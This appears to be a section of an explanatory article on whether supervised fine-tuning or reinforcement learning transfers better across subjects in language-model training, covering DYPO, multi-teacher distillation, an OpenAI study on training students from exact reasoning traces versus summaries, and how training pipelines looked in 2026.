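SFT followed by RL did better in mathematics than either method alone, but the later RL did not improve SFT's poor results in science. RL similarly failed to restore the performance of Chu and colleagues' over-trained navigation model. LUFFY and DYPO avoided most of the loss in science and improved mathematics results further.

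Neither method clearly transferred better than RL alone, though. DYPO averaged 61.6 percent on the two science tests, compared with 61.4 for RL, and led by only two questions on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's headline gain of 13.3 points outside mathematics comes from comparing DYPO with SFT followed by RL.

Some of these differences may also come from answer formats. On GPQA-Diamond, the two SFT versions scored at about chance, and the original model scored well below that.

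With Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, SFT followed by RL averaged 52.6 percent on the science tests, almost the same as the 53.0 percent for RL alone, so starting with SFT doesn't always hurt transfer. DYPO reached 68.5 percent.

DYPO had an advantage over RL because it also trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B-A22B. Adding more teachers to ordinary SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond score from 24.7 to 33.3, about half the improvement that the full method achieved. The researchers argue that using several teachers averages out each one's quirks. However, the student trains on one teacher's trace at a time, so it could learn to reproduce several sets of quirks instead of an average.

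### Exact traces or summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher's exact reasoning. Two students started from the same pretrained model. One trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other trained on what users normally see, including final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools.

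OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the training tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The student trained on exact traces usually did better after SFT. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of compute OpenAI tested, while the student trained on summaries did better with less compute. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the further training was RL and the compute was the inference budget, the amount the model could use while answering.

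RL therefore seems to have made up for much of what the summaries left out. The student trained on exact traces may also have learned to reason at greater length, which would help only if it had enough compute to finish. As in the experiments with different SFT losses, an advantage after SFT did not reliably predict which model would be better after RL. Because both students were trained with both methods, the study doesn't show whether SFT or RL transfers better.

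### The order of stages in 2026

In a conversation for the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, Lambert and Timbers describe how the usual training sequence has changed. In 2022 and 2023, developers used SFT, trained a reward model on people's preferences, and then ran RL. By 2024, open projects were using SFT, then Direct Preference Optimization, then RL with automatic checks. After *DeepSeek-R1*, large-scale RL on reasoning became the main stage.

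Developers of leading models in 2026 reportedly train several specialist teachers, each with SFT and then RL in its own subject, and then combine the teachers' skills in one general student through on-policy distillation. MiMo Flash V2 is one example. Neither half of the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" describes such a model well.

Developers still use SFT on another model's traces earlier in training. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that they mainly use distillation to start reasoning habits, either in SFT or in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhang, Wu and Li note that many recent systems use only a light round of SFT before RL.

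These training sequences make it hard to compare SFT and RL in the largest models. To test transfer cleanly, researchers would train two copies of one large base model on the same questions, one with SFT and the other with RL, and test both in other subjects. DeepSeek-AI's stages differ in data as well as method, and OpenAI's study varies the traces instead of the method, so neither provides this test.
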